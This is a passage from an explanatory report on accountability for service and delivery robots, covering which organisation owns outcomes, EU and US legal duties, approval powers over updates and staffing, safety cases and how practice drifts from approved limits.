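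The best argument for making the supplier own the outcome is that it can repair a fault everywhere at once. After the near miss on the Pittsburgh kerb ramp, Starship corrected its map, which the university could not have done. But a supplier of general-purpose robots may not know that a hospital has sent one down a corridor with a steep ramp, and it cannot judge whether that corridor needs a robot. The hospital would also have less reason to check the ramp if the supplier owned every outcome.

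The deployer chose to offer the service and could have chosen not to. It also receives the income, so it can weigh the cost of a slower route against the benefit. Its weakness is technical knowledge. A café with one leased robot cannot examine the software, and it may not have enough money to meet the needs of a badly injured customer. But the café knows where its customers put their bags and seat their children, and it can return the robot.

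An operating contractor is closest to the danger, as Colin was in the airport example, but it works to someone else's specification. If the contract pays per delivery and fixes the number of operators, the contractor would own the results of terms it may have had little power to change. A deployer could also choose a contractor with few assets and replace it after a bad accident. The contractor would then be a moral crumple zone for the whole service, as an operator can be for a company.

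A city has the best claim to speak for passers-by, who have no contract with anyone. In Chicago, for example, only the city can limit the total number of Coco and Serve robots on one pavement. But cities also license scaffolding, café tables and street parties, and if a permit made the city answer for everything that followed, it would have to refuse most applications or set up a large robot department. It is more reasonable for the city to answer for the conditions it set in the permit and whether it checked them. An airport that commissions its own cleaning robots is in a different position because it is both deployer and host.

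Naming a responsible executive is useful in addition to holding an organisation responsible, but not as a substitute for it. It gives victims and regulators a specific person to question, and gives the executive a reason to ask difficult questions before the robots start work. However, she cannot personally compensate someone for a spinal fracture, and the company could put the blame on her to end an inquiry early.

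The deployer seems to be the best default owner of the outcome, mainly because it alone decides whether a particular place should have robots. One company may fill several roles. Perez's complaint alleges that Starship used the campus as a testing ground for its technology. If Starship also planned the service there, it was supplier, deployer and operating contractor, and could not blame a separate company in any of those roles.

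### The case for a single owner

ISO 31101 also gives the deployer overall responsibility for the service. An injured person then knows whom to approach first, and the deployer cannot assume that buying the robot took care of safety.

In 2010, a group of experts convened by two British research councils, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, wrote five principles of robotics. The fifth, in its version for the general public, reads: "It should be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot." In its commentary, the group noted that Britain had a register of who was responsible for each car, but nobody then had to register a cat. The group thought robots should be more like cars, because people may need to stop a robot that is doing harm and may want compensation from whoever is responsible. It suggested a licence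 and register, or a searchable online record for each robot.

Arizona requires every delivery robot to carry a marker with its owner's name, contact information and a unique identification number, according to Justia's *§ 28-1226* (2023). But the owner may be the wrong company to call. By some accounts, Bolt owned the robot in the Tallinn accident and Starship operated it, so a bystander who called the owner might have reached people who could not stop it. A better label would give the control room's phone number and the name of the organisation that owns the outcome.

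The EPSRC principle gives only limited support for having a single owner. It requires that people can find out who is responsible, and its commentary explicitly allows a designer and a user to share legal liability. A robot with three responsible companies would satisfy the principle if a passer-by could easily identify all three.

### The case for sharing

Tóth, Caruana and colleagues (2022), in *The Dawn of the AI Robots*, think that single owners suit simple cases better than hard ones. They argue that accountability spreads across more people and institutions as moral decisions move further from people to the machine and as *moral intensity* increases. They call this spread *accountability dispersal*. Moral intensity covers how strong the moral demands of a situation are and how many people one action can affect.

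The paper proposes the *accountability cluster*, a network of actors at several levels who together hold a use of robots to account. A cluster may include individual designers and users, companies, industry bodies, governments and international organisations. The cluster for a care-home robot, for example, might include the nurse, the home, the manufacturer and the care regulator. For each cluster, the paper also sorts uses of robots into illegal, immoral, permissible and *supererogatory*, which here means doing more good than anyone could demand.

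The framework is based on ethical theory rather than a study of how such networks perform. Tóth and colleagues acknowledge that high dispersal makes communication and coordination harder. A cluster is a good guide to who should be involved, but a patient's daughter who wants to know why the robot dropped her father still needs to know whom to contact.

The technical argument for sharing responsibility is newer. In *SoK*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 96 papers on the security and privacy of robots that run on foundation models, the large AI models behind chatbots. Such a robot may depend on a model provider, a manufacturer, an integrator, a cloud service and a platform operator as well as the deployer. They therefore call for *stack-level accountability*, which covers every layer of the technology, instead of holding only the final deployer responsible.

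The review's best support for this is an example in which somebody tampers with a model before the robot's manufacturer installs it. A monitor on the robot may block a dangerous movement, but the faulty model remains and can produce another. A deployer who was accountable for everything could switch the robot off but could not repair the model.

That is a good reason to give model providers and manufacturers duties of their own, but a weaker reason to relieve the deployer of its duties, since the deployer still chose to put the robot among patients and can refuse a system whose makers will not explain it. Gong and colleagues also found that these robots often lack unified records of where their components came from, how the models have changed and what the robot did at the time. Without such records, companies that share accountability could simply blame each other.

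### Whether sharing means that nobody answers

In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann used a game called the *volunteer's dilemma* to describe the danger of shared responsibility. Several parties each gain *b* if at least one of them does a job, and anyone who does it bears a cost *c*, which is smaller than *b*. For example, the supplier, the deployer and the contractor might each lose heavily from an accident unless one of them inspects a junction at night before robots use it.

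A company on its own will inspect, because *b* is larger than *c*. When *n* similar companies cannot coordinate, each is tempted to leave the inspection to the others. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each one skips it with a probability *q* that makes inspecting and skipping equally attractive:

b − c = b(1 − q^(n−1)), so q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

The chance that all the companies skip the inspection is q^n, which equals (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). The table assumes that an inspection costs a quarter of what each company stands to lose.

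| Companies that could inspect | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 3 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 18% |

Adding companies makes the junction less safe, even though each of them wants somebody to inspect it. The model leaves out a lot, since real companies differ in size and can talk to each other, but talking also lets them solve this problem. If the contract gives the night inspection to the deployer alone, the deployer is back in the top row, while the supplier can still be the only company with a duty to repair the camera. Companies can safely share accountability for a service if each task within it has one owner.

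Companies can share compensation more easily than an explanation or an apology. Under *joint and several liability*, the injured person can claim the full amount from any liable company without working out each company's share, and the company that pays can later recover part of the money from the others. But a victim who receives part of an explanation from each of three companies may understand very little.

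Organisations can therefore share responsibility and still be held accountable, but people need one organisation to go to first. The deployer can take that role if its contracts oblige the other companies involved to hand over records, make repairs and pay their share.

### Whom product law names

EU product law mostly addresses manufacturers. The 2024 Product Liability Directive makes them strictly liable for injuries caused by defective products and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect introduced by a later software update under its control. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim against the importer. When several companies are liable for the same damage, their liability is joint and several.

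Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market or enter service after that date. The robot in the Tallinn accident was already on the streets in October, so the 1985 directive applies to it. Under both directives, a company that presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name or trademark on a product can be liable as one. A deployer that puts its own branding on a robot should therefore check whether a court could find that it presents itself as the manufacturer.

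The directive does little for rights outcomes. It compensates for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some loss of property and data. A breach of privacy or an act of discrimination is not by itself grounds for a claim, so a wheelchair user who cannot use a kerb ramp for three traffic-light cycles would get no compensation.

The Machinery Regulation also focuses on the companies that make, import and sell machines. Hansato's guide for importers, *EU Machinery Regulation 2027* (2026), notes that the regulation applies from 20 January 2027 with no transition period. The regulation normally covers deployers only if they import robots or change one so much that they count as its manufacturer.

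### Article 26 and the robots it misses

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, on deployers, describes much of what an outcome owner would need. A company that uses a high-risk AI system must follow the supplier's instructions and monitor how the system works. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think the system may endanger people's health, safety or rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the supplier and the authorities and suspend use. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

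But Article 26 will not apply to most service robots. An AI system can count as high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of how it is used.

The product route covers AI that is a safety component of a product under certain EU laws, or is itself such a product, if an outside body must assess the product before sale. The Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment for machines whose safety functions depend on machine learning with "self-evolving" behaviour. A delivery robot that relies on learned software to brake for pedestrians might qualify, though it is unclear whether the wording covers software that stops learning before sale. A cleaning robot that stops when a conventional laser scanner detects an obstacle would not qualify.

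In 2026 the EU largely took machines out of this part of the Act. When the European Parliament gave its final approval, it promised "no overlapping rules for machinery product safety" (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The amendment moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. Only a handful of the Act's articles apply to Section B products, and Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended text, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that Article 26 is not one of them.

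The European Commission must write the AI Act's high-risk requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028, as Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* lists what it must carry over, including the Act's technical requirements and the supplier's duties on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. The list does not include Article 26 of the Act, which sets out the deployer's duties. By late 2028, the supplier of a robot with learned braking may have to design it so that people can oversee it, but neither law will require the deployer to assign a trained person with authority to do so.

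In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, trade union officials Ståhl and Romani (2026) criticise the delay. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person, so the emergency brake doesn't engage, and no record shows why. They want designers, manufacturers and deployers to answer for such accidents, not the driver. EU workplace law already gives workers some protection by requiring employers to provide safe equipment. A pedestrian beside a delivery robot has no employer to rely on, so the missing deployer duties matter more for her.

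The other route to high-risk status depends on what the robot does. Under Annex III of the Act, an airport robot would be high-risk if it identified travellers by their faces from a distance or read their emotions. A hospital robot that decided which emergency patients a doctor should see first would also be high-risk, as would a cleaning robot that also evaluated the cleaners' performance. Annex III does not list ordinary carrying, guiding or cleaning. Article 26 applies to the listed uses from 2 December 2027. Surgical robots are a separate case, because the 2024 Act lists medical devices in Section A of Annex I. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in regulated products.

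### Delivery-robot laws in Japan and the United States

Laws written for delivery robots usually name whoever runs them as responsible. Since 1 April 2023, Japan's Road Traffic Act has allowed small, remotely operated robots to use pavements at up to 6 km/h, under much the same rules as pedestrians. A business must notify the prefecture's public safety commission before running them, so the authorities know who is running a robot before anything goes wrong, much as the EPSRC group wanted.

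Virginia passed the first US state law on delivery robots in 2017, and many states followed. The Arizona Legislature's *28-1223. Operator* requires the operator to be a business with a human agent "capable of monitoring or exercising physical control" over the robot. The wording requires only the capability, although Fox 10 Phoenix describes it as a duty to monitor actively. If an employee was watching another robot but could have looked at the camera of the one reversing towards Perez, Starship may have complied with this clause but could still have been negligent.

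The statute makes the business the operator only for judging compliance with traffic law, so it does not settle who must pay Perez. Requesting a delivery or dispatching the robot does not by itself make someone the operator under the statute. The waiter who sends off a robot with a tray is the operator in ISO 31101, but someone who did the same with a delivery robot in Arizona would not be. A separate section, *§ 28-1228 — Insurance* (Counsel Stack, 2026), requires the business to carry at least $100,000 of general liability cover. That would pay for a broken wrist but might fall well short of the cost of a spinal fracture with lifelong effects.

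| Law | Whom it mainly names | Robots it covers | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturer | Any defective robot | Products entering the market after 9 December 2026 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Manufacturer, importer and distributor | Most robots, as machines | From 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Robots with an Annex III use | From 2 December 2027 |
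| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Robots with high-risk AI in Section A products, such as some surgical robots | From 2 August 2028 |
| Japan's Road Traffic Act | Business running the robot | Small, remotely operated delivery robots | Since 1 April 2023 |
| Arizona's delivery-device law | Business running the robot | Personal delivery devices | In force |

None of these laws requires a company to make one executive accountable for what its robots do. Article 26 comes closest because it requires a person with authority to oversee the AI system, but that person may have no say over the budget or the robot's route.

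### A rule for choosing the person

A company could appoint the most junior person who controls the deployment, its budget and its supplier contract to own the outcome. Someone who controls only the deployment can close a dangerous route but cannot pay for the extra operator who would make it safe to reopen. Someone who also controls the budget can hire that operator but cannot make the supplier repair a camera or hand over its logs.

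The word "lowest" is there because the chief executive controls all three in almost any company. Someone closer to the robots is more likely to know that the night shift is short-staffed or that a new advertisement has gone up beside a crossing.

The definition of *top management* in ISO 31101 is compatible with this rule. Top management means whoever directs and controls an organisation at the highest level, with the power to delegate authority and provide resources. If the safety management system covers only part of an organisation, top management means the people who run that part. A hospital could therefore treat its head of logistics as top management for the supply robots, provided she controls the money and the staff.

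| Candidate | Controls the deployment | Controls the budget | Controls the supplier contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of operations | Yes | Usually | Sometimes |
| Safety officer | May be able to stop it | Rarely | Rarely |
| Chief executive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data protection lead | No | No | May advise on the data clauses |

The head of operations is usually the best choice to own the outcome. If she lacks any authority she needs, it is most likely authority over the contract, because a purchasing department may have signed it. Being able to enforce, change or end the contract matters more than having signed it, and the company can give her those rights in a one-page memo.

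It is better for the person who decides how the delivery robots are used to own the outcome. The serious objection is that her bonus probably depends on completed deliveries, which can make her decisions dangerous. But if somebody else owned the outcome, she would make the same decisions under the same pressure and no longer have to answer for them. Her bonus should be changed instead, and someone independent should check her work.

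A safety officer who owned the outcome without controlling the budget and the contract would be in Ruth's position at the airport, even if the officer knew more about the hazards than anyone else in the building. If the company gave the officer control of both, the officer would be running the service and would need another safety officer to check it.

In a firm with eight employees and twelve robots, the chief executive may well be the right person to own the outcome. In a large company, she is too far from daily operations, and reports of near misses would reach her through several managers who each have a reason to soften them. She should still answer for whether the head of operations has the powers needed to own the outcome.

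Even where the main risk is to rights, the data protection lead is much better suited to advising on rights than to owning the outcome, because she doesn't choose the cameras or the routes. CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve* describes two class actions that accuse the companies of illegally collecting biometric information, such as measurements of people's faces. A data protection lead might have foreseen such claims.

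### When the three powers do not meet

In some organisations, nobody below the very top has all three powers the rule requires. A hospital's ward managers may control the corridors while the estates department holds the budget and a regional purchasing body holds the supplier contract. In a restaurant franchise, the parent company may choose the robot and negotiate with the supplier, while the local owner rents it and decides where it drives.

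The rule is still useful here because applying it reveals the problem before the robots arrive. The parent company could give the local owner a written right to demand repairs and records directly from the supplier. Or it could take over the whole service, decide where robots may drive in every restaurant, and appoint its own owner. If it named the local owner while these powers remained divided, it would repeat the airport's mistake with Ruth.

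A company could also abuse the rule by moving the supplier contract up to a committee, so that only the committee holds all three powers. A committee can approve a contract, but it is hard to question, and its members can easily use it to avoid personal responsibility. In that case, one member should hold all three powers between meetings.

The rule also doesn't ensure that the owner learns about problems. Agnes had a title and a stop button, but she heard nothing about the travellers' walking sticks. Even an owner with all the right powers needs to receive complaints and near-miss reports directly, including those that people send to the supplier or the host.

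On the Arizona campus, the unnamed remote operator would fail every part of the test. A Starship manager in charge of the campus fleet would control the deployment and perhaps its budget. Starship supplies its own robots there, so the manager would need authority over its engineers, rather than a supplier contract, to change how the robots reverse. If only a vice-president in another city can order that change, the vice-president is the owner. The university would need someone to answer for the narrower decision of whether robots should have been driving past that garage.

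## Authority to decide and approve

Even if a hospital's head of logistics is accountable for the outcome of its robot service, she will not make every decision about the robots. The supplier writes the software, a contractor fills the shifts, and the purchasing department negotiates the lease. Everyone involved needs to know which of these decisions can go ahead without her.

### Five powers over a decision

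When people say that a manager was "involved in" a decision, they may mean that she had any of five powers.

| Power | What the holder can do | What happens if she doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Choose what to do | Nothing |
| Approve | Let someone else's proposal go ahead, or refuse it | The proposal waits |
| Veto | Block someone else's proposal | The proposal goes ahead |
| Advise | Give an opinion that the decider must consider | The proposal goes ahead after a fair chance to comment |
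| Be informed | Learn what others have decided | The proposal goes ahead |

Approval and veto powers can both stop a proposed change, but they have different effects when the person holding the power doesn't respond. A change that needs her approval waits, whereas a change she can only veto goes ahead. Someone seeking approval also has to show that the change is safe enough, while someone with a veto has to hear about the change in time and find the flaw herself, often without the supplier's test results. Approval is therefore the better choice for changes that could hurt somebody before anyone notices a problem.

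The RACI chart has letters for advising (C) and being informed (I), but none for a veto, and its A can mean either deciding or approving, so two managers can read the same chart differently. Suppose a robot contractor emails a hospital, "We plan to add the fourth floor on Monday," and nobody replies. The contractor takes the silence as approval, while the hospital thinks the email was early notice of a plan that will need approval later. As a result, the robots are on the fourth floor on Monday without anyone having approved it.

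Advice can also be recorded as approval. If a safety officer attends a meeting and argues against a new route, the minutes may record that "safety reviewed the plan". After an accident, she could share the blame for a decision she opposed. A simple protection is to write down, for each kind of decision, who holds which power and what silence means.

### Seven decisions and the evidence for them

A robot service involves at least seven kinds of decision that deserve a named approver.

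| Decision | Evidence the approver needs |
|---|---|
| Purchase or lease | A reason to use robots at all; the supplier's record of failures elsewhere; contract terms on updates, repairs and logs; the views of people who will work beside the robots |
| Site acceptance | A safety case for this building; trials there at the busiest hours |
| Acceptance of remaining risk | The dangers that remain, the people exposed to them, and the precautions the deployer rejected, with reasons |
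| New task or area | A comparison with the use the supplier intended; a revised safety case; a check on whether legal duties will change |
| Software update | A plain account of what the robots will do differently; tests of that version under local conditions; a way back to the old version |
| Staffing, or robots per operator | Workload and response times, measured at the busiest hours |
| Exception to a rule | The reason, a substitute precaution and an end date |

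The outcome owner can let a shift supervisor approve small exceptions, because the supervisor is there when they come up. The owner should accept the remaining risk herself, because no one below her has the budget to reduce it.

Several of these decisions depend mainly on a safety case, which has to show that the robots are safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. For example, a hospital might claim that its robots can safely share a lift lobby with patients' beds. The argument could be that the robots wait behind a line, detect the wheels of a bed, and stop in time. The evidence would include trials with real beds in that lobby.

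*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports what six British regulatory and assurance bodies expect from a safety case. The bodies, which included the Health and Safety Executive and the Civil Aviation Authority, met researchers in Manchester in September 2024 to discuss inspection robots. They wanted a safety case to cover normal operation and the fallback modes a robot enters when something fails. They also asked for evidence on foreseeable misuse and proof that a human operator can step in when necessary. Testing should combine simulation with physical trials and begin in a restricted area. The amount of evidence should match the complexity of what the robot does, so a café with one tray-carrying robot would not need as much evidence as a hospital.

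The same report calls for explicit assumptions about the robot's capabilities and surroundings. These may be the most useful pages for an approver, because she can use them to see when her approval stops being valid. If the case assumes that the lift doors stay open for eight seconds and a technician shortens that to five, somebody needs to look at the case again. The assumptions work as a safeguard only if a particular person watches for such changes.

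The workshop's findings are regulators' opinions rather than trial results, and they concern robots that inspect railway lines, nuclear rooms and piers. A hospital corridor has fewer extreme hazards but many more people who have had no safety instruction, so a hospital's safety case would need more evidence about visitors, children and patients than the workshop's examples suggest.

A safety case can also miss a serious danger. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long flying record was already safe. People who write a safety case usually want the project to go ahead, so the approver should ask somebody else to look for its weakest step. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023),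 in *What's my role?*, note that some cases need outside scrutiny, for instance by a regulator. They add that after an accident, a court can consult the safety case to see who was supposed to control the risk.

Changes in staffing get less attention than changes in software, although they can matter as much. Suppose each robot needs an operator's help 2% of the time, independently of the others. If one operator looks after *n* robots, the chance that at least two need help at the same moment is

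1 − 0.98^n − n × 0.02 × 0.98^(n−1)

With six robots, one has to wait for help about 0.6% of the time, or three and a half minutes in a ten-hour day. With twelve, it is about 2.3%, or fourteen minutes, so doubling the number of robots roughly quadruples the waiting time. The real figures are probably higher, because robots tend to need help at the same time, for instance when a lift breaks down. A manager who sees only that the average operator is busy for a quarter of the shift could approve the change without noticing the increase in waiting time.

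### What buyers and users look for

The purchase decision comes first and limits all later ones, since a lease that gives no right to logs or repairs is hard to fix afterwards. The people who approve the purchase often won't work with the robots themselves. Hostettler (2024) studied how far the two groups' concerns differ in *Using vs. Purchasing Industrial Robots*.

For the study, Hostettler interviewed 14 people at two small or medium-sized Swiss metal-cutting firms. Six were "deciders", directors and managers who had taken part in buying robots. The other eight worked with the robots on the shop floor. He showed each person pictures of a human worker, an industrial robot and a collaborative robot loading parts into a machine, and asked which differences mattered. He then used *laddering*, which means repeatedly asking why each difference mattered until the answers reached the person's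 basic values. The table converts some of his percentages into numbers of people.

| Topic the interviewee raised | Deciders (of 6) | Operators (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| A sound investment | 4 | 0 |
| Lower costs | 5 | 4 |
| Being able to plan the work | 0 | 5 |
| Peace of mind | 2 | 7 |
| Fear of job losses | 2 | 6 |
| Employees' safety | 4 | 3 |
| A robot that does what people tell it | 4 | 5 |

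Nearly everyone liked robots that took over repetitive, heavy work, and similar shares of deciders and operators valued predictability. But the two groups often valued the same feature for different reasons. Deciders associated a robot's ability to run unattended with output and costs, while operators associated it with less lifting and more interesting work. No operator mentioned a sound investment, and no decider mentioned being able to plan the work.

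Both groups took safety for granted because Swiss law requires these robots to meet safety standards, so the low numbers for safety do not mean that people thought it unimportant. One decider said, "There is no cost/benefit consideration, there is only 100%." Taking safety for granted may be reasonable for a fixed robot loading a machine tool, but it would be risky for somebody buying hospital robots, because a supplier's certificate cannot show whether a particular lift lobby is safe.

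The fourteen men in Hostettler's study all worked in one industry, already used robots and were positive about them. Their answers cannot show how hospital managers and porters would respond, as Hostettler largely acknowledges. The interviews recorded which topics the men raised, but not how they would choose if safety conflicted with cost. The study is still a reason to let operators advise on a purchase, since the deciders did not raise some of the operators' main concerns unprompted. It gives no guidance on patients and visitors, who neither buy robots nor work with them and would need someone to represent them.

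### An overnight update at a hospital

Suppose a hospital leases twelve delivery robots to carry medicines and linen, and a contractor runs them. The robots normally wait two metres from the lift doors. At 2 a.m. one day, the supplier installs an update that makes them wait right beside the doors so that they can board faster. The supplier tested the change in hotels, where it saved time and caused no trouble, but hotels rarely need to move beds out of lifts. At 7 a.m., porters bringing patients to surgery find robots standing where the beds have to turn.

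Nobody at the hospital could have prevented this under the original lease. The hospital then negotiates the right to hold updates until it approves them.

| Power over the update | Before the hospital can hold updates | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | The supplier's release manager, for every customer at once | The release manager decides what to offer; the contractor's fleet manager picks the night, once the hospital has approved |
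| Approve | Nobody outside the supplier | The hospital's head of logistics |
| Veto | Nobody outside the supplier | The hospital's safety officer, if the update changes how robots move near people |
| Advise | Nobody outside the supplier | Porters, the contractor's operators and the lift engineer |
| Be informed | The contractor, through a release note the next morning | Ward managers and night staff, before installation |

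The head of logistics now has time to ask a porter what would happen if the robots waited beside the doors. She could also try the update on one robot at a quiet lift for two nights. Asking the porters probably matters more here than the formal approval, because she might not have thought of the beds either.

The hospital needs more than a clause in the lease to control updates. The supplier has to send a notice that describes changes in behaviour, since the hospital could not have learned these from a note reading "improved lift performance". The robots must be able to run the old version while the rest of the supplier's fleet is updated, and the supplier must support that version for a reasonable time. Most importantly, the supplier's server must wait for the hospital's approval. If it still installs every update automatically, the head of logistics has only an advisory role, even if the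 lease requires approval.

The right to hold an update also brings responsibility. While she holds one, the robots keep any fault it would have fixed, and she can no longer say the supplier controlled everything. A cautious hospital lawyer might therefore prefer to decline the right, but whoever declined it would be as accountable as the airport director who refused Ruth a stop button.

A café that rents one robot on standard terms has little chance of negotiating any of this. It could choose a supplier that tries each update on a few robots before installing it on the rest, or at least insist on advance notice. Several small customers could also negotiate together.

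### Changes that move legal duties to the deployer

Some approvals have a legal effect that the approver may not expect. From 20 January 2027 the Machinery Regulation, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), will treat anyone who makes a *substantial modification* to a machine as its manufacturer. A modification is substantial if it meets all of these conditions:

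1. It happens after the machine has reached the market or entered service, and it may be physical or digital.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
3. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
4. The hazard or risk requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

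Whoever makes such a change must carry out the same assessment as a manufacturer and declare, on their sole responsibility, that the machine meets the regulation's requirements. These duties can be limited to the machines the change affects. They apply to a hospital but not to a private person who modifies a robot for their own use.

The supplier would probably remain the manufacturer after its lift update, because it planned the update. The hospital's approval does not change that. If the hospital mounted tall linen cabinets on the robots and then had to add ballast to stop them tipping over, it would become the manufacturer of the modified robots, unless the supplier had foreseen such cabinets. If the contractor did this work on its own initiative, the contractor might become the manufacturer, since the duties fall on whoever carries out the modification. The contract should therefore specify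 who may alter the robots.

The fourth condition leaves a gap because, read literally, it excludes from "substantial modification" a change that makes a robot more dangerous but calls only for staff training or a warning sign. A hospital could therefore create a danger in its corridors without taking on any of a manufacturer's duties. The legal conclusion that a change is not a substantial modification is not evidence that the change is safe, and the hospital's approver still has to deal with the danger.

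The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for AI systems. The Act calls the party with the main legal duties the *provider*. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the official text as amended in July 2026, a deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or gives a system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. Because the EU moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules, the last case is the most relevant to ordinary service robots. If the hospital used the robots' AI to rate how quickly porters worked, it would give a delivery system a purpose in employment, which the Act lists as high-risk. From December 2027, the hospital could then have a provider's duties for a system it did not build.

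Under the amended article, the original provider must normally help the new one by supplying technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. It owes none of this if it clearly stated that its system must not become a high-risk one. Such a statement in the supplier's manual could leave the hospital with the duties but without the documents it needs to fulfil them, so anyone approving a new purpose should check for one first.

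The boundary between an ordinary change and a substantial one is still uncertain. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a June 2026 report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that AI systems change frequently and that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. For a robot service, the more practical precaution is to compare each proposed change with the supplier's instructions. ISO 31101 supports this with an annex that classifies how a deployer's use of a robot relates to the restrictions the supplier intended.

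### Mapping who does what

A list of approvers can leave out a task nobody thought of. Ryan and colleagues, members of the York group that analysed the Tempe crash, developed a method for finding such gaps. Its basic unit is a sentence of the form "Actor A is responsible for occurrence O", where an actor can be a person, an organisation or an AI system, and an occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission.

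The method has two stages. A team of specialists first lists everyone and everything involved in running the system, then adds the people who developed it. The team draws these as a diagram, with arrows showing who is responsible for what, who uses whose work, and who is subordinate to whom. It then tests each task against seven prompts. The next table applies these prompts to the hospital's update, using invented examples.

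| Prompt | Possible problem with the hospital's update |
|---|---|
| Insufficient or partial | The supplier tests the update only in hotels |
| Misassigned | A purchasing clerk has to judge how robots behave near lifts |
| Overloaded | The night operator has to watch twelve robots and check the update |
| Duplicated or in conflict | The hospital and the contractor each approve different versions |
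| Missing | Nobody tells the porters |
| Early, late or in the wrong order | The release note arrives after installation |
| Incorrect | The note describes the wrong waiting distance |

The York group tried the method on an AI tool it was developing to predict whether a patient with type 2 diabetes will develop a related illness within six months. The team found that nobody had the task of checking the quality of the software tools used to build it, and added that task to the model. It also found that many of the proposed safeguards, such as discussing the prediction with the patient and giving priority to clinical judgement, gave the doctor more to do. The tool could therefore increase the doctor's burden and make the doctor easy to blame. The same could happen to porters if a hospital relied on them to watch for every robot hazard.

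The evidence for the method is thin so far. Besides the diabetes tool, the researchers applied it to the Tempe crash, where they already knew what had gone wrong. Experts and peer reviewers have examined the work, but nobody has shown that it prevents accidents in a working robot service. The researchers also left the pedestrian out of the Tempe diagram because she had no task to perform. They plan to work on including such people. A service-robot map would need them from the start, because the approval is supposed to protect the patient on a bed in the lift lobby, who has no task there.

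### When practice drifts from the approved limits

A correct record of who holds authority can become outdated when practice changes. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) examines this difference between the authority an organisation has on paper and the authority people use in practice. Shariff, an independent researcher, wrote mainly about AI software in companies but extends the framework to robots, using the example of a machine whose certified safety settings somebody has quietly adjusted on the shop floor to meet a production target.

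The framework describes each piece of authority with six elements:

1. the *actor* who holds it;
2. the *action* it permits, such as approving;
3. the *object*, such as a particular update;
4. the *context* in which it applies, such as one hospital;
5. the *justification*, such as a contract clause or policy;
6. the *DNA-Coefficient*, a score for how far practice differs from the first five elements.

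The first five elements would be useful in any approval record. They also have to match across people's actual behaviour, the organisation's vocabulary, its procedures, its software and the physical world. In Shariff's invented example, a company promotes someone to regional director, with the power to approve large discounts, but sales staff still ask her predecessor, whom the computer system still lists as the approver. A hospital could have the same problem if its head of logistics changed jobs but the supplier's server kept sending approval requests to her old account.

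Shariff proposes three ways to estimate the sixth element: comparing recorded approvers with the people who actually made past decisions, analysing who communicates with whom, and interviewing staff. Analysing communications would be intrusive, as Shariff acknowledges, and seems excessive for twelve robots. The first method takes little effort. If the hospital looked at its last 20 updates and found that the contractor had installed 14 before the head of logistics replied, practice would have differed from the rule 70% of the time. She would learn more from that figure than from a combined score, because it would show her something she can fix.

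Another proposal concerns who controls an AI system's goals, its permitted actions, and the records it checks to learn what it may do. Shariff warns that this control can be spread across engineers, purchasing staff and a vendor's settings, where ordinary approval rules do not apply. At the hospital, a default "install automatically" setting that nobody remembers choosing might be the most important approval decision.

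Shariff states that none of these measurements has been tested and that a pilot is still being planned. The framework also requires a business manager, a technical specialist and a governance specialist to confirm each score independently before anyone relies on it, which could be a heavy burden for a small deployer. The worry behind the framework has better support than the framework itself. In her 1996 study of the Challenger disaster, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how people at NASA gradually came to accept damage to the shuttle's rocket seals that the design had not allowed for. Each small departure seemed acceptable because the previous one had caused no accident. She called this the *normalisation of deviance*. An exception to a robot's speed limit also needs an end date so that people don't come to accept it as normal in the same way.

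### Approval gates and urgent fixes

Robot builders make the serious objection that approval gates can endanger the people they are meant to protect by delaying repairs. For example, a supplier might find a braking fault on Monday and send out a repair on Tuesday. If every customer then takes a week to approve it, the robots will drive with a known fault for that week.

Whether it is worth waiting depends on the update. Suppose that the existing fault causes *r* injuries a day and a review takes *d* days, so waiting costs about *r* × *d* injuries. The update has a probability *p* of containing a new fault, which the review catches with probability *c* and which would otherwise cause *h* injuries before anyone noticed. The review then prevents about *p* × *c* × *h* injuries, and waiting is worthwhile if

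p × c × h > r × d

The numbers below are invented, with *p* = 0.05, *c* = 0.6 and *h* = 0.5.

| | Faster boarding at lifts | Repair of a braking fault |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries a day without the update | 0 | 0.02 |
| Expected injuries from a five-day wait | 0 | 0.1 |
| Expected injuries that the review prevents | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Better choice | Wait | Install now |

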